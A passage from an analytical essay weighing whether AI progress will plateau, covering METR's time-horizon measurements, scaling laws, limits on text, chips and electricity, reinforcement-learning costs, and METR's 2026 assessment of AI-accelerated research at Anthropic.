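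The shape of the curve is another weakness. METR tried changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell because the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had produced a shallow curve that stayed high for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

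METR then fitted about ten other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR replies that most of these results are still within its published intervals, but that is mainly because the intervals are so wide. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting used the same slope for every model.

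Some of the corrections contradict one another. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are too high by a factor of about ten because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. To pass 80% of all one-hour tasks, a model has to pass some of the unusually hard ones, and these lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's alternative curves raised the 80% horizon instead, so the 50% horizon is the safer of the two figures.

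*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether each doubling is an equal step. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. When Fithian let the data determine the relation for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

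Horizons rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in early 2023 to about 40 minutes with o1 in late 2024, but across most of that range, longer tasks were hardly any harder. The later rise to 12 hours took less time and was probably a larger improvement in ability.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that it is a mistake to call METR's tasks exhausted when models still have plenty of room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%. This is a fair point about reliability, and METR does publish 80% horizons. But a stricter success rate can't make an old set of tasks useful for long, because a few faulty tasks at every length could keep any model below 95%.

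Marcus also notes that the chart covers only software tasks and that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the broader Epoch index. Witkin adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. An unrepresentative group would shift every horizon up or down together, which matters for claims about what a model can do today but much less for claims about growth.

Witkin's and Lee's complaint that the tasks are too clean and self-contained is harder to answer with better statistics. METR conceded this from the start, saying in its 2025 post that the best models could not reliably do even fairly simple computer work, such as a remote assistant's, and that it was unclear how its results related to real-world impact. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests that the gap between test results and real work is still large. The more open-ended tasks from November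 partly address the complaint, but people have to judge the results, so METR can't run them as cheaply or score them as consistently.

### What an open-ended scale can show about a ceiling

A plateau would be easier to recognise on these scales than on any single benchmark. Horizons would stop growing while many tasks in the suite remained unsolved, and new models would gain few points on the Epoch index even though its harder benchmarks left plenty of room for improvement. Neither had happened by November 2026. This is good evidence that AI had not reached a plateau in software and mathematics, and better evidence than a list of solved benchmarks, because it doesn't depend on any one test having room for higher scores.

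The same scales can't show that there is no ceiling. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit more than one pattern of growth. A curve that will level off at a horizon of a year can look just like an exponential while horizons are still measured in hours. Extrapolating from 12 hours to a year of work also assumes that long projects are hard for the same reasons as short ones. A year-long project may depend much more on choosing the right goal, or on learning from experience, which Ord noted is missing from METR's tasks.

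A time horizon can be any length, because human working time has no maximum, but the longest task in a set limits the horizons it can measure. The Epoch index is similarly limited by its hardest benchmark. With *a* = 2, a model's estimated ability rises by 0.02 units when its score goes from 50% to 51%, but by 0.35 units when its score goes from 98% to 99%. Near the top of the hardest benchmark, a few faulty questions can therefore change the estimate more than a real improvement would.

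Researchers can keep the scale useful only by adding harder tasks as quickly as models solve the old ones. Extending METR's longest tasks from 30 hours to 160 allows the scale to measure about 2.4 more doublings. If time horizons double every four months, models would reach the new limit in about ten months.

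## The argument that data and compute will run short

Time horizons have doubled every few months partly because AI developers keep using more computing power, or *compute*. Premise 4 is that compute and the other inputs keep growing. The strongest case against it is that steady progress may require exponentially growing inputs. If so, progress will slow when that growth stops, and it has to stop eventually because the supply of text, chips and electricity is finite.

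### What a scaling law states

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data or the compute used to train it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early ones for language models in 2020. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

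*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the *loss*, another name for log-perplexity, the average of −ln *p* that measured prediction in OpenAI's figures earlier. The three terms are separate sources of error:

- *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", nobody can be sure whether the next word is "tea" or "coffee".
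- *A*/*N*^α is the error that comes from the model being too small. *N* is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.
- *B*/*D*^β is the error that comes from training on too little text. *D* is the number of training tokens.

Hoffmann's team estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training an infinitely large model on the same text would remove only the 0.084, so developers would need more text to reduce the 0.163.

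Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations. If developers divide their compute between size and data in the best way, the reducible error (everything except *E*) shrinks in proportion to *C*^−γ, where *C* is compute and γ = αβ/(α + β). Halving it therefore takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute:

| Exponent γ | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times |
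| 0.10 | about 1,000 times |
| 0.15 | about 100 times |
| 0.30 | about 10 times |

The constants from Hoffmann's team give an exponent of about 0.15, which means that halving the reducible error takes about 90 times as much compute. Kaplan's team found an exponent of 0.05, which implies a millionfold increase, but their formula has no *E* (the irreducible loss), so that increase halves the entire loss. Halving only Chinchilla's reducible error would lower its total loss from 1.94 to 1.81.

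### Poor returns or large gains

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these scaling laws describe very poor returns. Both axes of the usual chart are logarithmic, which obscures how much compute each improvement takes. On Kaplan's chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. If accuracy means 1 divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that developers had already achieved one such halving. A second would take another millionfold increase, and if they wanted a third, "probably it's game over".

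Some people in the industry describe the returns similarly but are happy with them. *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On that view, every tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence.

The main reply to Ord is that small drops in the loss have brought large gains in ability. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 19%, yet GPT-3 and GPT-4 could each do things their predecessors couldn't. According to OpenAI's figures, the loss fell by 23% between a model that could hold a conversation and one that produced groundbreaking mathematics.

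A small drop in loss can matter a lot because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a hundred is the result of reasoning, such as the answer to a calculation, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 5% to 80%. Its loss on that token falls from 3.00 to 0.22, but its average loss falls by only 0.028. For Chinchilla that would be a drop of 1.4%, though the model would have gone from nearly always getting the calculation wrong to usually getting it right.

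Ord accepts part of this reply. He thinks real-world value may grow much faster than the technical measures, which could justify enormous costs to a company that hopes to automate much of human labour. He also says that scaling looks worse under the law from Hoffmann's team, because their curve bends away from a straight line and gains become even more expensive. But the bend is weak evidence against scaling, because any curve that approaches a floor has to bend, and *E* is a floor for even the best predictor.

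This reply isn't enough to defend premise 4, however. Even if every 70-fold increase brings a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the leaps can continue only as long as further 70-fold increases are possible.

### Human-written text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the forecast. They estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and expected models to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still gives that range. It also reports that some leading researchers believe the supply of good text has already run out.

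The later forecast follows from arithmetic. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. If a model uses 30 trillion, developers can increase that tenfold before they reach 300 trillion. Under the law from Hoffmann's team, text should grow roughly with the square root of compute, so ten times the text goes with a hundred times the compute. If training compute quadruples every year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

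It is less certain how much a shortage would hurt. With the original constants, going from 30 to 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.033, slightly more than in the calculation example, and text beyond that could lower it by at most another 0.036. But these estimates apply the formula far outside the range in which anyone fitted it. When Epoch AI researchers refitted it in 2024, they got a data term for Chinchilla about half as large.

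Developers can also train on text that AI has written. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that this *synthetic data* can fully replace human text in *pre-training*, the first stage of training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the resulting model is no better than one trained on real data. Small models and models built for narrow tasks have done well when trained only on synthetic text. Synthetic data works much better in the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

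Developers can get more out of human text by selecting it carefully. Stanford HAI's main example is Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, whose developers carefully removed duplicates and chose good material. Stanford HAI calls its results on several benchmarks comparable to those of Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion parameters. That description is generous for the one benchmark it charts, the 2025 AIME, where Olmo scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so Olmo failed three times as many problems. Its score is still remarkable for a model with about one ninetieth of the parameters.

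RLVR needs far less human text because models practise on their own attempts, so a text shortage would do the least harm to progress on checkable tasks. Models have relied much more on human writing for work that is hard to check. This limit on premise 4 therefore also weakens premise 2.

### Chips and electric power

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and at the end of 2025 it equalled about 17 million Nvidia H100 chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, and its expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. The chips also need specialized fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An accident, a blockade or a slow factory expansion affecting one of these firms could hold back the whole industry, though none would limit AI permanently.

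Electricity is a harder limit. AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly enough to supply New York State at its busiest hour. Chips have become about ten times as efficient over the past decade, or 1.26 times a year. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and efficiency improves at its past rate, power use has to grow about 2.6-fold a year:

| End of year | AI data-centre power at the recent growth rate |
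|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 gigawatts |
| 2026 | 77 gigawatts |
| 2027 | 200 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 520 gigawatts |

The United States uses about 480 gigawatts of electricity on average, in total. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so no country or group of countries is likely to add that much by 2028. More efficient chips would help, but efficiency would have to improve about 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.26-fold just to halve the 2028 figure. The remaining 260 gigawatts would still be more than half of US use. The growth of the past few years therefore has to slow before the end of the decade, probably well before.

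Voters may slow the expansion sooner. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Americans rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Whether investors will keep paying for the expansion is a separate question.

### What reinforcement learning and long reasoning cost

Since 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. In *The Scaling Series*, Ord argues that both methods take a lot of compute for the improvement they bring. A model gets feedback on every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it gets feedback only once, at the end of an attempt. Ord estimates that this cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

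A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one *bit* of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token, or 28,000 times as much. The gap widens on harder problems because attempts are usually longer and the average verdict carries less information, about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time.

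But some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in ordinary text is about which of two equally good words the writer happened to choose, while a verdict is always about whether the work succeeded. Ord's ratio therefore probably overstates how inefficient this training is at improving the abilities people want.

Scaling up reinforcement learning also added little to total training compute at first, because developers used so little of it. Suppose it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training. Developers can then increase it a hundredfold and only double the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by about 9. The early gains came while reinforcement learning was still a small share of total compute, and that period can happen only once.

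Ord found that most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from models' ability to make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. Companies can spread the cost of training over millions of customers, but they pay for the longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. Ord also asks whether costs have risen in a way that METR's time horizons don't show. Over seven years, the best models' parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains have offset part of the added cost. If the cost of a task has still grown faster than the time a person would need to do it, the newest agents are becoming less competitive with people on the longest tasks.

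The best counterargument is that prices are falling. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. An ability that is very expensive at first may be cheap two years later. The newest abilities are still expensive, but if prices keep falling, high costs will delay their wide use by a few years at most.

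Developers can also turn long reasoning into training data. They let a model think for a long time, keep the answers that a checker accepts, and train the next model to reach them more directly. Ord himself notes that this could set off a form of self-improvement. The method works best on tasks where a checker can reject bad answers.

A single answer can still be very valuable. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that logarithmic returns might not matter if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The essay leaves open whether such thresholds exist, but OpenAI's mathematics results suggest that they do in at least one field. The company said each of its ten August results cost under $2,000, far less than a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take.

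### The AI100 panel, Sutskever and Hooker

In November 2026, a panel of twelve experts chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge reviewed these limits in the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), whose reports Stanford University publishes every five years. In *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, Smith (2026) summarises the report as saying that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier toward reasoning and more compute at the time of use. Constantin adds that the panel expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms and smaller models.

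The same report concludes that if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. It does not forecast a plateau, and the panel has good reason to be careful. According to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news report, a 2021 report doubted that AI would develop common-sense reasoning, and large language models soon proved it wrong.

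Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. This is compatible with the other Stanford publication, because the AI Index is about results rather than a method's inputs. But the AI Index bases its claim partly on a rise from 60% to nearly 100% on SWE-bench Verified, the flawed test that OpenAI had already abandoned.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, argued in a December 2024 talk that pre-training as people knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. A year later he told Dwarkesh Patel that the field was going back from an age of scaling to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do, which a hundred times more compute might not fix. His argument was against one method, scaling, and he still expected AI that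 learns as well as a person within five to twenty years.

Sara Hooker, who sat on the AI100 panel, goes further in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She points out that small recent models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, which shouldn't happen if size matters most. She also stresses that scaling laws predict a model's loss well but its abilities much less well. *AI scaling myths* makes a similar case and says there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

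Hooker's evidence counts against large models but not obviously against continued progress. If better methods let a small model do what once required a huge one, a shortage of chips matters less. The largest models may also still be growing. Reported sizes have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years, but Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing theirs.

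### How far better algorithms can compensate

Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows by a factor of about four a year and that better algorithms contribute another factor of three, which together multiply effective compute by about 12 a year. Genewein and colleagues give similar estimates. The table shows how long another 70-fold increase, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take if compute grew more slowly.

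| Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Time for a 70-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year, as before | 12-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| 1.5-fold a year, from cheaper chips alone | 4.5-fold a year | 2.8 years |
| None | 3-fold a year | 3.9 years |

So even if compute stopped growing completely, progress would continue at a little less than half its current speed. That slowdown would be noticeable, but it isn't what most people mean by a plateau.

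The last row is probably too optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. With a fixed supply of chips, the threefold yearly gain might shrink, though it might grow if AI systems took over much of the research. Ord adds that these improvements have reduced the compute needed for every result by a constant factor without changing the exponent, so each further halving of the error still multiplies the compute needed by the same amount as before.

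He does think the exponent could change. Like Erdil, he takes the human brain as proof that a much more efficient method of learning is possible. If someone discovered one, developers could immediately run it on the huge data centres they had built for the inefficient method, and abilities might jump.

### Why the curves do not settle it

It is tempting to look at the curve of progress itself for signs of a limit, but S-curves, as in the earlier example of two kinds of work, look exponential at first. The usual S-curve is the *logistic* curve, whose growth rate at any moment is

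*r*(1 − *x*/*K*),

where *r* is the initial rate, *x* the present level and *K* the ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, growth still proceeds at 95% of its initial rate. Suppose time horizons had a ceiling of 240 hours and the best model had reached 12. If the doubling time had started at 4 months, it would now be 4.2. No one could detect that change, since the independent reanalysis of METR's data put the doubling time anywhere between 3.7 and 5.1 months. Yet only 17 months later, horizons would have reached half their ceiling and growth would have fallen to half its initial rate.

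A slowdown in one method is just as hard to interpret, because another method may take over. Pre-training supplied most of the gains until about 2023, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning supplied many of the later ones. Each method may follow its own S-curve, but if a new curve begins as the last one flattens, overall progress can continue at a steady rate.

Some other technologies have kept improving after one measure of progress levelled off, and some have not. The clock speed of computer processors stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but computing power kept growing because engineers put many processors to work at once. The speed of airliners levelled off in the 1960s, and nothing faster has carried passengers except Concorde and its Soviet rival. An engineer could not have predicted either outcome from the speed curve without also knowing about the heat that fast processors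 give off or the fuel that supersonic aircraft burn.

### Earlier predictions of a wall

People have predicted a wall several times since 2022, and enough time has passed to see what happened:

| Date | Prediction or warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* | GPT-4 came out a year later and was far more capable than GPT-3 |
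| 2022 | Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026 | In 2024 they moved the range to 2026–2032 |
| November 2024 | Press reports on the model that became GPT-4.5 described disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs | GPT-4.5 had a short life, but reasoning models such as o3 made large gains |
| August 2025 | After GPT-5, Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better | The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 to 167 by September 2026 |

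Marcus argued that deep learning alone would not produce reliable reasoning, which was a more careful claim than the title of his essay. Models do still make confident mistakes, but readers who expected progress to stop were wrong.

The GPT-4.5 reports came closest to being right. Ord writes that the model used about ten times as much pre-training as GPT-4 and that OpenAI then "quietly retired" it. He took this as a sign that the era of scaling up pre-training was ending, which now looks premature. OpenAI's figures show that prediction kept improving after GPT-4, though they don't separate the gains from larger runs from those due to better data or algorithms.

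GPT-5 disappointed people mainly because they compared it with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had released several models in between, so each step looked small. But in the six months after GPT-5's release, METR's longest measured time horizon more than tripled.

These failed predictions are a reason to distrust the next claim that a particular method or dataset is about to run out, because developers have so far found another. They are much weaker evidence that electricity won't run short, because every method developers have switched to also needs electricity to run chips in data centres.

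## Whether AI that speeds up AI research removes the limits

The main reply to the case for a plateau is that AI may find ways around the limits. Programs can check much of AI research. If a model proposes a change to a training method, a program can train one small network with the change and one without it, then compare their losses on text that neither was trained on. If a model rewrites software to run faster, a program can time it and confirm that the output hasn't changed. By premise 1, AI should become good at this work. It could then search for methods that need less text, fewer chips or less electricity, and perhaps for a way of learning as efficient as the brain's.

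But these checks are fast and need little compute only when the models are small. A change that helps a small network may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, and a test at full size can take months and a large share of a company's chips. Whether a method works at full size is therefore a well-defined question that can't be checked quickly, much like whether a diet prolongs life. Relying on quick checks also steers research towards whatever they measure. A program can confirm in minutes that a model has a lower loss, but it can't easily confirm that the model gives better advice.

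### When the loop sustains itself

Researchers call this process *recursive self-improvement*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. A weaker feedback loop exists once AI helps people do AI research, because better AI then speeds up the next improvement.

Two numbers determine whether the loop can keep progress accelerating. Each doubling of AI's efficiency takes *k* times as much research work as the one before, and each doubling speeds up research by a factor of *s*. Each doubling therefore takes *k*/*s* times as long as the last, so progress keeps accelerating if *k* is smaller than *s*.

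Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each round doubles the speed of research, so that *s* = 2:

| Round | Months if each round takes 1.5 times as much work as the last | Months if each round takes 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 27 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 60.8 |

With *k* = 1.5, each year of research yields more than the year before. Any number of rounds takes less than 48 months in total, so the formula implies infinite efficiency within four years. That can't happen, so something the formula leaves out would have to stop the process. Progress could still be very fast long before that point. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

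With *k* = 3, each year yields less than the year before, although research keeps getting faster. Without the feedback, though, the second round would take 36 months instead of 18. AI can therefore speed up research a lot without making the loop self-sustaining. Companies also keep adding chips and staff, so progress can accelerate for a while even if the loop would fade without them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

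The most direct evidence of how much AI now speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and internal surveys and documents, and they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

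Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities "on well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

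The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. One is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If scores now rise by 19 points a year and seemed to rise by 10 before, the factor is 1.9, but if the earlier rise was actually 13.6 points, the factor is 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Also, "twice as fast" on such an index does not mean that the models became useful twice as quickly.

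Much of the evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic's technical description of Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without lastingly changing pace.

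### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. A new method can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI, for example, attributes an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities to reasoning models.

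In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because employees gave them with little thought and partly because individual gains differ from the company's overall gain. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI tools made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

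METR found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it would like. Even with access to the evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

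Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. His reasons are plausible, but they don't help a reader decide whether AI's share is 80% or 40%.

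METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already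 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's conclusion is worth taking seriously partly because it went against expectations. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The restriction to "well-specified tasks" limits the finding more than the redactions do. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR also notes that growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the finding could also understate the acceleration. The finding therefore provides little evidence about whether progress on hard-to-check work has sped up too, the same doubt about transfer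 that applied to premise 2.

### Two earlier verdicts on the loop

Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 essay that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is far too weak. The same month, Cunningham and colleagues found that such loops were not yet self-sustaining.

The report is evidence against Naam's view of how much AI contributes to AI research. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast at one of the leading companies, the feedback is already substantial. But the report doesn't weaken his later argument that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do in practice, because Anthropic's index also consists of benchmarks. If progress on real work has sped up much less than progress on benchmarks, the feedback could still be as weak as he thinks for the practical abilities that matter.

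Cunningham and colleagues' finding is compatible with a twofold speed-up. To overturn it, METR would have to show that each improvement brings the next one sooner even without extra chips and staff. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute may still have been growing. The doubling could also be a one-time gain from giving every researcher an AI assistant, in which case the pace would stay at about twice the old one. If the loop is sustaining itself, the pace should keep rising, to three and then four times the old one, while outside inputs grow no faster than before. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, though a few months is a short time to tell these cases apart.

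Forecasts of full automation assume that bottlenecks won't slow the current trend. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-complete automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. Both could be right, but the trend would look the same today if bottlenecks were about to slow it.

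### Compute for experiments

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster researchers soon have to wait for computers. AI can help a team write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but running it still takes chips, power and clean data. O'Shei accepts that AI tools help Anthropic in practice, but regards this as a much weaker claim than the claim that AI can improve itself unimpeded.

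Large gains for individuals can become modest gains for a company. Suppose an experiment takes six days of people's work and four days of computing. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their part takes half a day and the experiment takes 4.5 days, so research goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if their part took no time, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. The factor of 12 in the employee polls and the factor of about 2 in METR's estimate can therefore both be true.

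But AI can shorten the four days by making the software more efficient, designing smaller experiments that answer the same question, or stopping hopeless runs early. The main disagreement is over how far this can go. O'Shei gives a general argument without measurements, while METR examined Anthropic's data and found no sign that compute for experiments would prevent further progress within a year. METR's finding deserves more weight for that year, but it doesn't cover later years, when research might need much larger experiments.

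### Research judgement

AI would also have to choose which experiments are worth running. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI working entirely on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. This fits the weak results Kinniment and colleagues obtained on judgement tasks.

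Thomas Kwa of METR thinks AI already helps with more than coding (Kwa 2026). Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers once spent half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed mix of code and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the mix isn't fixed or that much of the new code is worth less.

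Kwa assumes the code is as good as before and concludes that coding agents have more than doubled the average researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. A commenter on Kwa's note suggests a less impressive explanation, that a team tests many more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. If that is common at Anthropic, the amount of code is a poor measure of research.

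Judgement and compute can partly replace each other. If one idea in twenty works, a team has to run about twenty experiments for each success. If better judgement raises that to one in five, the team needs only about five, the same gain as having four times as many chips. AI companies could also train models to predict the results of past experiments, because a program can check the predictions against the records. That would turn part of research judgement into a checkable task, but it would help least with ideas unlike anything the company has tried.

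### Ideas that get harder to find

As researchers use up the easy improvements, each new one takes more work, which raises *k*. METR had expected this to prevent a marked acceleration at Anthropic unless some other input grew remarkably fast. If METR's estimate is right, that input has probably been AI's own work.

Rising difficulty doesn't by itself stop a loop. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But that increase was spread over roughly twenty doublings, so each took only about 15% more work than the one before (*k* ≈ 1.15). If the researchers' speed had also doubled each time, each doubling would have taken less time than the last.

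The margin for AI algorithms looks much narrower. Their efficiency has grown about threefold a year. If that pace was steady and the research input also grew threefold a year, each doubling took twice as much input as the last, so *k* = 2. But *k* depends on which input matters. If progress depends mainly on researchers, and their number grew 1.5-fold a year, *k* is only about 1.3. If it depends mainly on experiments, and the compute for them grew as fast as the world's AI capacity (3.3-fold a year), *k* is about 2.1. With *s* = 2, the loop would easily sustain itself in the first case and just fail in the second. These figures are rough, but they show why the dispute about compute for experiments matters, because AI can supply more research labour almost at once, while making and powering new chips takes factories and power stations.

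### Reaching a ceiling sooner

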